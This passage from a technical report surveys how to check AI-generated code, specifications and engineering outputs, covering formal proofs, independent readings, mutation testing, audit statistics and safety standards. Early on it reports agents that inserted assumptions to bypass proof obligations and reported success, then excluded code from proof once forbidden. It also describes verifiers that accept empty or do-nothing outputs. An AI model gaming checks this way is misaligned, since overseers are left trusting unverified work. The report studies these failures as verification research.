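| SHA hash functions, AES encryption, X25519 key exchange | the code computes the specified function | published test vectors; timing measurements for AES and X25519 |
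| Encryption and signatures designed to resist quantum computers | mainly no run-time errors | published test vectors; timing measurements for some |
| TLS, IKEv2 and SSH network protocols | no run-time errors | communication with established programs |
| Hash map written by a person | the code meets contracts written by a person | unit tests |

Two defects show the difference. In FrodoKEM, one of the quantum-resistant schemes, the agent's routine packed two bits into each coefficient, which is right only for the smallest version of the scheme. Every proof obligation passed, as did the test vectors for the smallest version. Only the vectors for the larger versions revealed the error. Philipp calls this a correct proof of a wrong specification. Since the proof covered only run-time errors, it would be more exact to say that nobody had specified how many bits to pack.

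The SSH error was harder to see. The standard derives each encryption key by hashing four fields in a fixed order, and the agent swapped two of them. The proofs still passed. The initial handshake with OpenSSH, an established implementation, also succeeded, because the handshake doesn't use those keys. The first encrypted packet then failed. If the agent had written both ends of the connection and tested them against each other, both would probably have derived the same wrong keys, and the test would have passed.

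The agents also found ways to pass the check without proving all the code. When one agent could not prove some obligations, it inserted statements that told GNATprove to assume the missing facts, then reported success. After Philipp's instructions forbade this, the agent excluded code from proof in many places. A blanket ban on exclusions would not work because SPARK cannot model some code, such as network access. A script could list every assumption and exclusion, but a person has to judge whether each one is justified.

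The FrodoKEM proof took about six hours of supervision, compared with roughly six weeks for a junior developer on a similar implementation. This is a single comparison, but if such time savings are typical, writing and reviewing the specification will become the larger part of the work.

### Conformance and fidelity

Shashank explicitly distinguishes conformance from fidelity, a distinction needed to understand the errors in SSH and in the factory plan. Conformance is agreement between the artefact and a formal specification, and a program can often decide it. Fidelity is agreement between that specification and what the requester meant. No program can decide fidelity in general, because what the requester meant exists only as prose or in somebody's head, but a program can still find evidence against it. If two people formalise the same sentence and a program finds a behaviour that satisfies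 only one version, at least one version is wrong.

Shashank's Formal Context Protocol (FCP), published in November 2026, uses this idea. One language model splits the request into individual requirements, each linked to a quotation from the request, and flags ambiguous phrases. Two other models, working separately and without seeing the artefact, each write a formal reading of every requirement. Ordinary programs and solvers then compare the readings and check the artefact against both. For code, FCP certifies a requirement only if the artefact satisfies both readings, the readings are equivalent, no other requirement conflicts with it, and its text isn't flagged as ambiguous. Any other requirement leads to a question for the requester or a reported failure.

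In one example, a request for a shop's checkout function included the rules that shipping is free on orders of $50 or more and that adding items must never lower the amount charged. With the shop's $4.99 shipping fee, a $49.99 cart costs $54.98 and a $50.00 cart costs $50.00, so no program can charge that fee and obey both rules. Three Claude models noticed the conflict, and each resolved it differently. Haiku 5.5 charged $4.98 for shipping at $50.00, Opus 5.5 reduced the fee just below the threshold, and Sonnet 5.5 let the total fall. Each model wrote a test suite that enforced its own choice, and the suites had between 134 and 745 passing tests.

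### Eight routes to false assurance

Shashank lists eight situations in which a correct proof can lead a team to wrongly certify a requirement, and the evidence that would expose each one.

| Problem | How the proof misleads | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous property | its trigger never occurs, or every possible behaviour satisfies it | a proof that the trigger is unreachable |
| Overreaching assumption | it rules out behaviour of the artefact itself | a reachable state in which no input is allowed |
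| Unfaithful reading | the formal property differs from what the requester meant | a behaviour on which two readings disagree |
| Contradictory requirements | no artefact can satisfy them all | an input for which every output breaks a rule |
| Undetermined output | the request leaves a choice open | two permitted behaviours with different outputs |
| Weak properties | a faulty change to the artefact would violate none of them | an altered artefact that still passes |
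| Dependence on a component | a rule holds only while, say, a language model behaves well | a violation once the component may do anything |
| Faulty tool | the prover or the translation is wrong | two provers disagree, or a replay gives another result |

Only the unfaithful reading requires a person's judgment. For the others, a program can search for the evidence, though it will not always find it.

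A property of the form "if A, then B" gets **a vacuous pass** when A is never true. For example, "if the buffer is full, a write changes nothing" holds whenever the buffer is not full. If the formal condition for "full" can never be true, the property holds for every design, including one that overwrites data when its buffer is full. In hardware design, engineers write such properties as assertions, and a prover checks them against the circuit. In *Towards Reliable LLM-Assisted Verification Artifact Generation in EDA*, Qayyum, Ain and colleagues give two further causes of vacuous passes, which are that an assumption may exclude the case of interest or that part of the property may have no effect on the result.

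Vacuous passes are common in generated assertions. In *LLM Assisted Verification Assertion Generation*, Mali and Karfa (2026) examined two assertion generators on two designs, and their counts add up to 244 vacuous assertions out of 905, or 27%. They trace the problem to signal names that do not exist in the circuit, which the language model invented or took from the specification. The standard coverage measure was still 70–86%, so a team that looked only at proofs and coverage would have missed the problem.

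An assumption can cause the same problem even when the names are correct. One of the models in Shashank's study treated the rule "the producer shall not push while full" as an assumption about the buffer's surroundings. The prover then excluded every case in which the producer pushes data into a full buffer, which were the cases where the buffer's own protection mattered.

Contradictory requirements may each look reasonable and even have a valid proof. A solver can prove that Sonnet's checkout function gives free shipping from $50, but not that the shop wanted that rule to take precedence. Contradictions can also arise by accident. One of Shashank's hardware specifications required a response within 12 cycles, but FCP's analysis showed that no design meeting the other rules could guarantee one in fewer than 17.

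**Weak properties** hold for the right reasons but rule out too few incorrect designs. Mali and Karfa had a model write eight assertions for a simple adder from a deliberately vague description. The prover confirmed them all, but they covered only 7.5% of the design. One remedy is to plant faults in the circuit and check which ones the assertions catch. In *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification*, Krishnamurthy, Chitnis and Prodromakis (2026) feed the missed faults back to the model so that it can strengthen its assertions. In their experiments, the assertions caught 90–100% of the valid faults on six designs and 36.8% on a seventh, where some faults had no visible effect within the period the proof covered.

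Whether a guarantee depends on a component's behaviour matters most for agents. Shashank used a solver to check a shop's returns assistant, allowing the language model inside it to propose any action. In a plain agent loop, every rule depended on what the model proposed, and the solver's first counterexample was a $406 refund in the first turn. With a guard of 91 lines of Python around the model, eight of the nine rules held whatever the model proposed. The ninth conflicted with another rule in the instructions.

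### What the protocol certified

In the hardware study, Shashank introduced single faults into four small designs, which produced 244 violated requirements. Language models wrote assertions from the specifications. All 98 formalised requirements were well formed, but only 44 matched the intended meaning. A workflow that trusted the assertions would have certified 56 of the 244 violated requirements (23%), while FCP certified none.

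The models wrote these assertions without access to the faulty circuits, so the 23% comes from misread or incomplete assertions, not from a generator repeating its own mistake. One set of assertions for a buffer accounts for 30 of the 56, and the rate would be 14% without it.

FCP avoided these errors by accepting much less. The table shows what happened under different acceptance rules, for correct designs and for faulty ones.

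| Rule for accepting a requirement | Accepted on correct designs (of 104) | Violated requirements certified (of 244) |
|---|---|---|
| One model's assertion is proved | 92 | 56 |
| Both models' assertions are proved | 77 | 10 |
| Both are proved, and equivalent given the fewest other requirements needed | 64 | 5 |
| Both are proved, and equivalent given all other requirements, which are proved too | 31 | 0 |
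| Both are proved, and equivalent on their own | 7 | 0 |

Under the fourth rule, engineers would have to review 70% of the requirements on designs that were in fact correct.

In the code study, three models wrote programs for ten requests, including the checkout function. Shashank had planted a contradiction in every request, so every program was bound to break some rule as written. The programs contained 33 violations of the intended requirements, and the models' own tests caught none of them. This shows that a passing test suite doesn't reveal how its author resolved a contradiction. The models' summaries did name the conflict in 25 of 30 cases, which would have warned a person who read them. Because every request was contradictory, the result doesn't show that passing tests are worthless for ordinary code.

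FCP certified three of the 33, all on one task. A gift card may hold at most $500, and loading $100 or more earns a $5 bonus. The program must reject "a load that would take it over" the limit. Suppose a customer loads $495.01 onto an empty card. If the rule is read literally, the program must accept the load because it is below the limit, and the bonus then takes the balance to $500.01. Both formal readings instead counted the bonus towards the limit, so they required the program to reject the load, and all three programs did. Since the readings agreed with each other and with the code, FCP certified the rule about loads for each program.

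The models' interpretation is sensible, and many customers and shops would prefer it, but Shashank had recorded a different one as the requester's intention. FCP had flagged the ambiguous phrase in the requirement about the limit, but not in the requirement about loads, which also depends on what the phrase means. Proving the code for all inputs did not reveal the mismatch, because the proofs used the same interpretation as the models.

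### Why generated checks inherit mistakes

A generator that writes its own checks can repeat a mistake in them, either by deriving the check from the faulty artefact or by misreading the request the same way both times.

Mali and Karfa illustrate the first with an adder whose carry rule was wrong. An adder should carry a 1 to the next column when at least two of its three inputs (the two digits and the incoming carry) are 1. The faulty circuit ignored the incoming carry and carried a 1 only when both digits were 1, so 3 + 1 gave 0. A model wrote 14 assertions from this circuit, but only five held for a correct adder. The other nine were therefore not necessary conditions for correctness.

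In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured this effect in ordinary programs. They collected faulty solutions from five language models and asked the same models to write tests. Tests written in the same conversation as the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults. Tests written in a new conversation, from the task description alone, detected 25%. Both figures are low partly because the researchers chose faults that few of the benchmark's own tests exposed.

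Showing the model both the code and the description was hardly better than showing it the code alone. Asking it to reason step by step or to verify its tests did not close the gap, and neither the number of tests nor the amount of code they ran explained it. The gap seems to come from the expected results. A test may run the faulty line and then assert that the faulty output is right. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) likewise found that only about 3% of tests written from buggy code failed on that code and passed on the corrected version.

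Hiding the code removes that influence but does not correct the misreading. If a generator wrongly treats the beam from the earlier sections as having fixed ends, it may well write a check that the ends do not rotate. That check would pass the generator's wrong calculation and reject the correct one. Having a second model write the check helps only to the extent that it doesn't make the same mistake, and models' errors are often correlated. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), the models' test suites caught at most about 30% of the faults, even though the models received inputs known to trigger those faults and explicit descriptions of the intended behaviour.

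Generated checks are better suited to simple, explicit requirements. In *LLM-based Satisfiability Checking of String Requirements by Consistent Data and Checker Generation*, Chen, Babikian and colleagues (2025) asked models to write small Python checkers for rules such as "an email address contains exactly one @ character". The best of these checkers made no errors on the test data. Such rules leave little to interpret, and a person can read each checker in seconds.

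### Independent readings

Comparing separate readings is useful mainly when they disagree. In Shashank's hardware study, all 45 disagreements between the two models involved a real error. Of the 11 requirements on which they agreed, two were wrong. After the gift-card failure, Shashank added another reader, instructed to adopt an interpretation the others had not chosen. This removed the three false certificates but also withheld 12 of 87 correct ones. A revised rule withheld only three. Shashank designed both rules after seeing the failure, so they still need to be tested on new tasks.

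Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, try to make the readings differ by design. In one of their examples, a program must return the last position at which a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is no such position. Of 30 generated specifications, the most common appeared eight times and allowed −1 for every input, so it would accept a program that always returned −1. The correct specification appeared only five times, so a vote would have chosen the wrong one. A correct program can still be proved to satisfy a specification like this, which is why *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) warns against judging specifications by whether one program satisfies them.

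For each task, Dai and colleagues build two small formal languages with different building blocks and have the model write the specification in both. They accept the specification only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent. The table compares this method with two others on two sets of programming problems, HumanEval+ and the harder LiveCodeBench. The shares of correct specifications, as judged by tests, are averages over three model settings.

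| Method | HumanEval+: tasks with an accepted specification | HumanEval+: accepted specifications that are correct | LiveCodeBench: tasks with an accepted specification | LiveCodeBench: accepted specifications that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round trip through English | 65% | 55% | 52% | 29% |
| Vote among 30 samples | 73% | 58% | 49% | 44% |
| Two different languages | 30% | 67% | 9% | 58% |

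The two-language method gives the most reliable specifications, but a third of those it accepts on HumanEval+ are wrong, and it accepts no specification for most tasks. Some of the model's misreadings appear in both languages. When both versions of a HumanEval+ specification were wrong, they were wrong in the same way 22% of the time, compared with 25% for two versions in one language. In engineering work, agreement between the two versions can justify reviewing a specification later, but not skipping the review.

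### Examples for the requester, and checks written by people

Only the requester can settle what the request meant, and a concrete case is easier to judge than a formula. For the gift-card problem, the question is whether an empty card should accept a load of $495.01. For the checkout function, FCP asks which rule should take precedence at $50, whether the $50 refers to the price before or after discounts, and how to round half a cent. The answers apply to every later implementation. They also make automatic repair safer, since a repair based on a misreading can overwrite a correct value, as happened with some of the MooseBench inputs.

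*Intent Formalization* (2026) reports that interactive methods of this kind improve developers' correctness on benchmark problems. The main difficulty is the number of questions they ask. For the short gift-card request, an automated run of FCP certified seven requirements and asked 24 questions. Shashank counted the decisions but didn't measure how long people took to make them or how often they answered carelessly.

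A team may not need solvers to find the ambiguity. Shashank ran FCP on short programming problems from another benchmark, including versions that other researchers had made ambiguous, inconsistent or incomplete. FCP asked a question backed by a solver on 34 of the 53 altered requests it could process. The same language model, when told to ask questions before coding, asked on about 56 of 60 altered requests and on only one of 20 unaltered ones. For short requests, telling the model to ask questions is therefore an easy first step. The solver adds a specific input for which the answer to its question matters.

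Checks written by people are the most independent of the generator. In Philipp's collection, a person wrote the contracts for the hash map, so the proof compared the code with a separate statement of what it should do. The published test vectors and the established SSH program served the same purpose for components whose contracts the agent had written. Other people had produced them from the standard without seeing the agent's code, and testing against them caught the two defects that the proofs missed.

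People misread requests too, and writing a full specification by hand takes much of the time that the generator was meant to save. But a few human-written examples can catch many misreadings if they test the points on which readings are likely to differ. For the beam, one line stating that the ends carry no moment is enough to reject the fixed-end answer. Philipp suggests that standards bodies publish formal specifications alongside their prose. With a formal specification for SSH, the proof would have failed on the swapped fields. Most engineering requests aren't covered by a standards body, so the client or the responsible engineer has to state such conditions.

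## Testing the checker and deciding what else the workflow needs

When a team has no sufficient check, it needs to know how good its necessary-condition check is. The team can run the check on artefacts already known to be correct or wrong and count how often it rejects correct ones and passes wrong ones. The labels must come from somewhere other than the check. If a team builds its set of wrong artefacts from the ones the check rejected, the check will appear to catch every error.

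### Trying the check on correct artefacts

Every correct artefact must pass a necessary-condition check, so if the check rejects even one artefact labelled correct, the condition, its code or the label is wrong. The test artefacts also have to vary, because correct answers for a hundred uniformly loaded beams would all pass a symmetry test that rejects every correct answer for an off-centre load.

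Testing a check matters most when a language model wrote it. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports that such checks for programming problems wrongly rejected 58–92% of correct solutions. Discarding the checks that failed on known-correct solutions reduced the rate to 5% or less, but left fewer checks. In one part of the study, 115 of 164 test suites ran normally but expected the wrong outputs, and only 15 crashed, so confirming that the suites ran would have exposed few of the bad ones.

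Harsher tests can also reject correct work. In *Measuring the Checker*, Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) studied checks on GPU kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics chips. Computers round each sum, so two correct kernels that add the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different results. With extreme inputs, the difference can exceed the check's tolerance. Their reconstruction of a published recipe for random testing rejected correct kernels 107 times.

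A check with a low average error rate can still fail often on one group of tasks. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) tested a verifier on 1,200 outputs with preset labels. The verifier wrongly rejected 6 of the 400 valid outputs, or 1.5%. But all six were among the 24 valid geometric outputs, so its false-rejection rate for that group was 25%.

The labels themselves may be wrong. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested how well language models review hardware designs, using 120 pairs of designs, each with one labeled correct and one labeled faulty. In six pairs, the design labeled faulty was equivalent to the correct one and had failed its test only because of how the simulator handled delays and starting values. These six pairs accounted for half of the bugs that the models had apparently missed.

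### Planted faults and real errors

Engineers can produce many wrong artefacts by changing correct ones, for example by replacing a plus with a minus. This is called mutation testing, and MooseBench used it to test its verifier. Some changes don't affect what the artefact does, so passing them is not a mistake. Du and colleagues planted 10,303 faults in correct kernels and counted only the 7,384 for which they found a valid input that made the altered kernel fail.

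They then ran the official check of KernelBench, a benchmark for generated kernels. The check missed 16.9% of these faults, but the miss rate varied widely between kinds of fault.

| Kind of fault | Example | Planted | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | a plus becomes a minus | 3,349 | 8.7% |
| Indexing | rows and columns change places | 749 | 14.4% |
| Semantic | a tie goes to the wrong item | 858 | 14.9% |
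| Boundary | a loop stops one step early | 1,735 | 22.9% |
| Synchronisation | a step no longer waits for the others | 400 | 27.8% |
| Precision | a running total keeps fewer digits | 271 | 78.6% |

The overall rate therefore depends on the mix of planted faults, nearly half of which were arithmetic. If a generator's errors were half arithmetic and half precision, the false-pass rate would be about 44%.

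The faults a checker misses also show what to fix in it. In one KernelBench problem, a kernel must turn 393,216 numbers into shares that add up to 1. The average share is about 0.0000025, but the check tolerates an error of 0.01, so a kernel that returns only zeros passes. Running more random inputs would not help. Du and colleagues chose inputs to expose the planted faults. Two per problem detected 98.0% of the faults, compared with 83.1% for the five official inputs. When they chose the inputs using half of the faults and tested them on the other half, detection was 94.8%. This figure is fairer because inputs tend to do better on the faults used to choose them.

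Planted faults can be easier to catch than the generator's own errors. Mahmud compared the two on the same 42 hardware designs. Twelve language-model reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) in total, but only 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%). Mahmud suggests this is because a planted fault changes one visible symbol, while a generator's bug is in code written to look right.

Deterministic checks aren't affected by appearances, but they can show a similar gap because a planted fault usually changes one part of an artefact and leaves it inconsistent with the rest. For example, changing one value in a beam's moment diagram breaks equilibrium, whereas the fixed-end diagram satisfies it.

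The gap can also be in the opposite direction, as in the factory simulations, where the researchers wrote the checks after seeing the agents' errors.

*FlyCatcher* (2026) cites research that found a strong correlation between detecting planted faults and detecting real errors. *An Empirical Study of Foundation Models for Variability-Induced Compilation Errors* (2026) calls the relationship imperfect and dependent on context. A correlation is a good reason to compare two versions of a check by how well they detect planted faults, but it doesn't make that score an estimate of the false-pass rate on real work. Du and colleagues likewise use their scores to compare checks and to show that checks miss particular faults, but not to certify a kernel that passes.

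For that estimate, the team needs examples of the generator's own errors. It can run the generator on typical tasks, save the outputs before any filtering, and label them with a stronger method than the check. Near misses deserve particular attention. *Veritas* (2026) audited the official verifiers for 146 tasks in τ²-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. On 33 tasks, the verifier rejected an agent that did nothing, yet accepted a nearly correct result. On another 24, the verifier's database comparison accepted even the agent that did nothing.

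The team should decide what counts as wrong before anyone labels the outputs. In *KernelAudit*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) audited six checkers of GPU kernels under a strict rule that a kernel must not use a ready-made library for its main computation. In their two main collections, 56–71% of the accepted kernels they could judge broke a requirement. Human reviewers who allowed openly declared library use put the figure at 44–52%. Two reviewers disagreed on 29 of 120 kernels, and a third person had to decide.

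*Knowledge boundary probing and demand-guided intervention for LLM-based power system code generation* (2026) dealt with this by setting a rule in advance. A deviation from the reference counted as an error unless it still described the intended physical situation and was either mathematically equivalent or a choice that the request left open. Engineers then reviewed all 610 outputs that had passed an automatic comparison, including those that no other test had flagged.

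### What a clean audit supports

Planted faults and saved errors measure how well the check works. To find out how far to trust the outputs that pass, the team can audit a random sample of them. Suppose it examines n accepted outputs thoroughly and finds no errors. If the residual error rate is r, the chance of this result is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of r that makes this chance 5%:

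(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r ≈ 3/n,

because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. Thirty clean outputs support an error rate below about 10%, 300 support one below about 1%, and 3,000 support one below about 0.1%.

To support an error rate below 1%, a team needs to audit 299 outputs if it finds no errors, 473 if it finds one and 628 if it finds two. It should fix the sample size beforehand, because stopping as soon as the result looks good makes the bound too optimistic.

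The bound applies only to the generator, instructions, check and mix of tasks that produced the sample, so the team has to audit again after switching models. It also describes the mix as a whole. If one task in 20 is a cantilever, a sample of 300 contains about 15 of them, and 15 clean results support only an upper bound of 18% on the error rate for cantilevers. A team that cares about cantilevers should sample them separately.

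The calculation also assumes that the auditor finds every error. If the auditor misses one in five, 300 clean results support an error rate below about 1.25% instead of 1%.

This method is impractical for confirming very low error rates, because supporting 99.999% reliability would take about 300,000 outputs without an error. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* also finds that testing at this level needs prohibitively many samples, and that language models' failures follow strong systematic patterns. Those patterns suggest looking where errors are likely to cluster, which can find them sooner. However, the error rate in that sample is not an estimate for all tasks, because the sample is no longer random.

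### An audit of 177 verdicts

An October 2026 audit illustrates these numbers in practice. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to disprove false mathematical statements, which they made by removing a condition from a theorem. For example, removing "greater than 2" from "every prime number greater than 2 is odd" gives a false statement that the number 2 disproves. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a separate checking program for each of 4,707 statements.

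One author then judged 177 of the trained models' answers independently of the programs' verdicts. The programs had accepted 101 of these, of which 99 were valid counterexamples, and rejected 76, of which 74 were invalid. Zouak and colleagues report a "false-accept rate" of 2.0%, which is the residual error rate, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. With only two errors in 101, the 95% interval runs from about 0.2% to 7%, so the audit can't support a claim that 98% or more of accepted answers are right.

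Because the audit covered rejected answers too, it also gives a rough false-pass rate. Answers from the models trained with the programs' verdicts passed about half the time. In 1,000 such answers, about 10 of the 500 accepted and 487 of the 500 rejected would be wrong. The programs would therefore pass about 10 of the 497 wrong answers, a false-pass rate of 2%.

Two of the four disputed verdicts were wrong acceptances. One accepted answer met all the remaining conditions but did not contradict the conclusion, and the other described an impossible mathematical object. The other two verdicts were wrong rejections. One came from instructions that gave the wrong name for a software function. The other concerned a statement that was still true after the condition was removed, so the model was right to offer no counterexample. Zouak and colleagues attribute none of the four verdicts to a faulty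 checking program, which is hard to reconcile with the first wrong acceptance, since the program was supposed to test whether the answer contradicted the conclusion.

The audit used real outputs instead of planted faults, which makes it more relevant to actual use. But one author did all the judging. The 177 answers also involved at most 177 of the 4,707 programs, so the result applies to the method of generating checking programs, not to each program.

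### What should follow a pass

Once a team has an estimate of the residual error rate, it can decide what to do with outputs that pass. Let r be that rate, d the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer would catch, and C the cost of an undetected error. Reviewing one accepted output saves on average

r × d × C.

With r = 2% and d = 80%, this is $80 if an undetected error costs $5,000, and $800 if it costs $50,000. A $200 review is worthwhile only in the second case. If an error could injure someone, a dollar calculation is not enough, and whether to review depends on the applicable safety rules.

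Automatic use makes sense when errors do little harm, are easy to undo or are likely to show up in a later test, as with a draft that an engineer will rework anyway.

**Sampled review** gives little direct protection, since reviewing one output in 20 leaves 95% of the wrong ones unexamined. It is mainly useful for showing that something has changed. If a new kind of error appears, the first wrong output to be sampled will be, on average, the 20th produced, however common the error is, so the team needs to be able to find and withdraw the earlier 19.

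**An independent reference** can catch systematic errors that pass the check, as the reference models did for the factory simulations. This works only if the reference doesn't contain the same misreading. Building a second simulation may take days, but an engineer can calculate wL²/8 for the simply supported beam in a minute. A reference is therefore most attractive when a simpler calculation gives part of the answer, or when one reference serves many similar tasks.

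**Full expert review** suits unfamiliar tasks and errors that would have serious consequences, but reviewers also reject correct work. Mahmud's results show how much this can matter when a language model does the first review. On 114 pairs of designs, 11 of the 12 models accepted at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but the share of correct designs that the models rejected ranged from 2% to 59%. If these rates applied to 1,000 designs, 950 of them correct, GPT-5.4 would flag 48 of the 50 faulty designs and 275 correct ones, while Claude Haiku 5.5 would flag the same number of faulty designs but only 17 correct ones. An engineer who has to examine 275 false alarms will probably start to ignore the warnings.

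Asking the same reviewer several times did not help in Mahmud's tests, because 93–94% of the designs received the same verdict all five times. Asking for the reasoning before the verdict raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 70% to 86%. Most of the faulty designs came from an older family of code models, so a team should measure a reviewer's miss rate on outputs from the team's own generator that pass its check.

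Every stricter rule also withholds more outputs. InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test* (2026) found that voting and self-correction withheld doubtful records but did not correct them, and it recommends tracking yield as well as accuracy. The kernel study shows how large this tradeoff can be. For each of 232 tasks, Li and colleagues ran several checks on the same five candidate kernels, and each check selected one kernel or none. Human reviewers then labelled the selected kernels, counting forbidden library use as well as wrong results as "unsafe".

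| Check | Tasks with a delivered kernel | Unsafe | Other delivered kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelGYM | 210 | 73 | 137 |
| CUDA-Agent | 93 | 14 | 79 |
| Stricter audit | 62 | 1 or 2 | 60 or 61 |

Compared with the stricter audit, KernelGYM delivers about 77 more usable kernels and about 72 more unsafe ones. It is the better choice only if the harm from an unsafe kernel is at most slightly greater than the benefit from a usable one. The stricter audit withheld most candidates mainly because it lacked evidence. It approved 184 of the 1,160 candidates, rejected 187 and could not decide on 789. Collecting more evidence about those 789 could yield more usable kernels without lowering the standard.

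### What safety standards require

Some industries have rules on when engineers may rely on a tool's output. In aviation, DO-178C covers the software on board an aircraft, and DO-330 covers the tools engineers use to build and test it. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises both as an acceptable way to comply with the agency's regulations, though not the only one.

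Under these standards, a tool may need qualification, a process that establishes whether a project can rely on it. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), an informational paper from the standards bodies' user group, explains that a tool needs qualification if it replaces, reduces or automates a required activity and nobody independently verifies its output. Most projects don't qualify their compilers, for example, because they test the compiled software.

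A language model that writes flight software could introduce errors, so a project that doesn't qualify the model has to verify everything it produces. Pothon writes in *Dissimilar tools* that reviews, analyses and other tools can share this work, but together they must meet all the objectives that apply to the output. A necessary-condition check covers only some of those objectives, so output that passes must still be verified against the rest.

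Qualifying the language model instead would be hard. For the most critical software, a code generator whose output nobody reviews must meet 76 objectives. A team that uses another company's model would probably struggle to supply the required evidence about how the model was developed.

A checker can miss an error in the software but can't introduce one. According to the *DO 330 Test Tool Qualification Technical Briefing* from LDRA, a vendor of testing tools, the qualification level a checker needs depends on how the project uses its result. If the project relies on the checker only for the test it automates, the lowest level applies, which has 14 objectives and requires no evidence of how the checker was developed. If the project also uses a pass to justify skipping other verification, the next level up applies for the two most critical classes of software. The Forum for Aeronautical Software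 adds that above the lowest level, the tools used to build a checker also need qualification unless someone verifies their output, which would include a language model that writes the checker.

For road vehicles, ISO 26262 bases the need to qualify a software tool on tool impact, which is whether the tool could introduce an error or fail to detect one, and tool error detection, which is how confident the team can be that something will prevent or catch the tool's errors. Siemens, a vendor of design software, summarises the standard as rating this confidence high, medium or lower. A tool that could cause an error needs no qualification if confidence in detection is high (the first tool confidence level), but needs it if confidence is medium or lower (the second or third level). A language model that writes vehicle software clearly has an impact, so whether it needs qualification depends on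 the checks and reviews after it. A check that passes 30% of wrong outputs would hardly justify high confidence on its own.

These rules do not address generated engineering outputs directly. DO-178C and DO-330 date from December 2011, and the Forum's 2020 paper on qualification doesn't mention AI. ISO/PAS 8800, a newer specification on AI in road vehicles, comes closer. Tudoor's *Tool management for compliance*, a vendor's guide, explains that the specification requires confidence in the tools used to develop AI models, such as data-labelling tools, and that the method in ISO 26262 is suitable for establishing that confidence. But building an AI model for a vehicle is a different task from using a language model to write a configuration or a simulation input. Neither the aviation rules nor ISO 26262 specifies how low a check's false-pass rate must be, so a team that wants to rely on a pass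 would have to justify its own figure to the certification authority or safety assessor.
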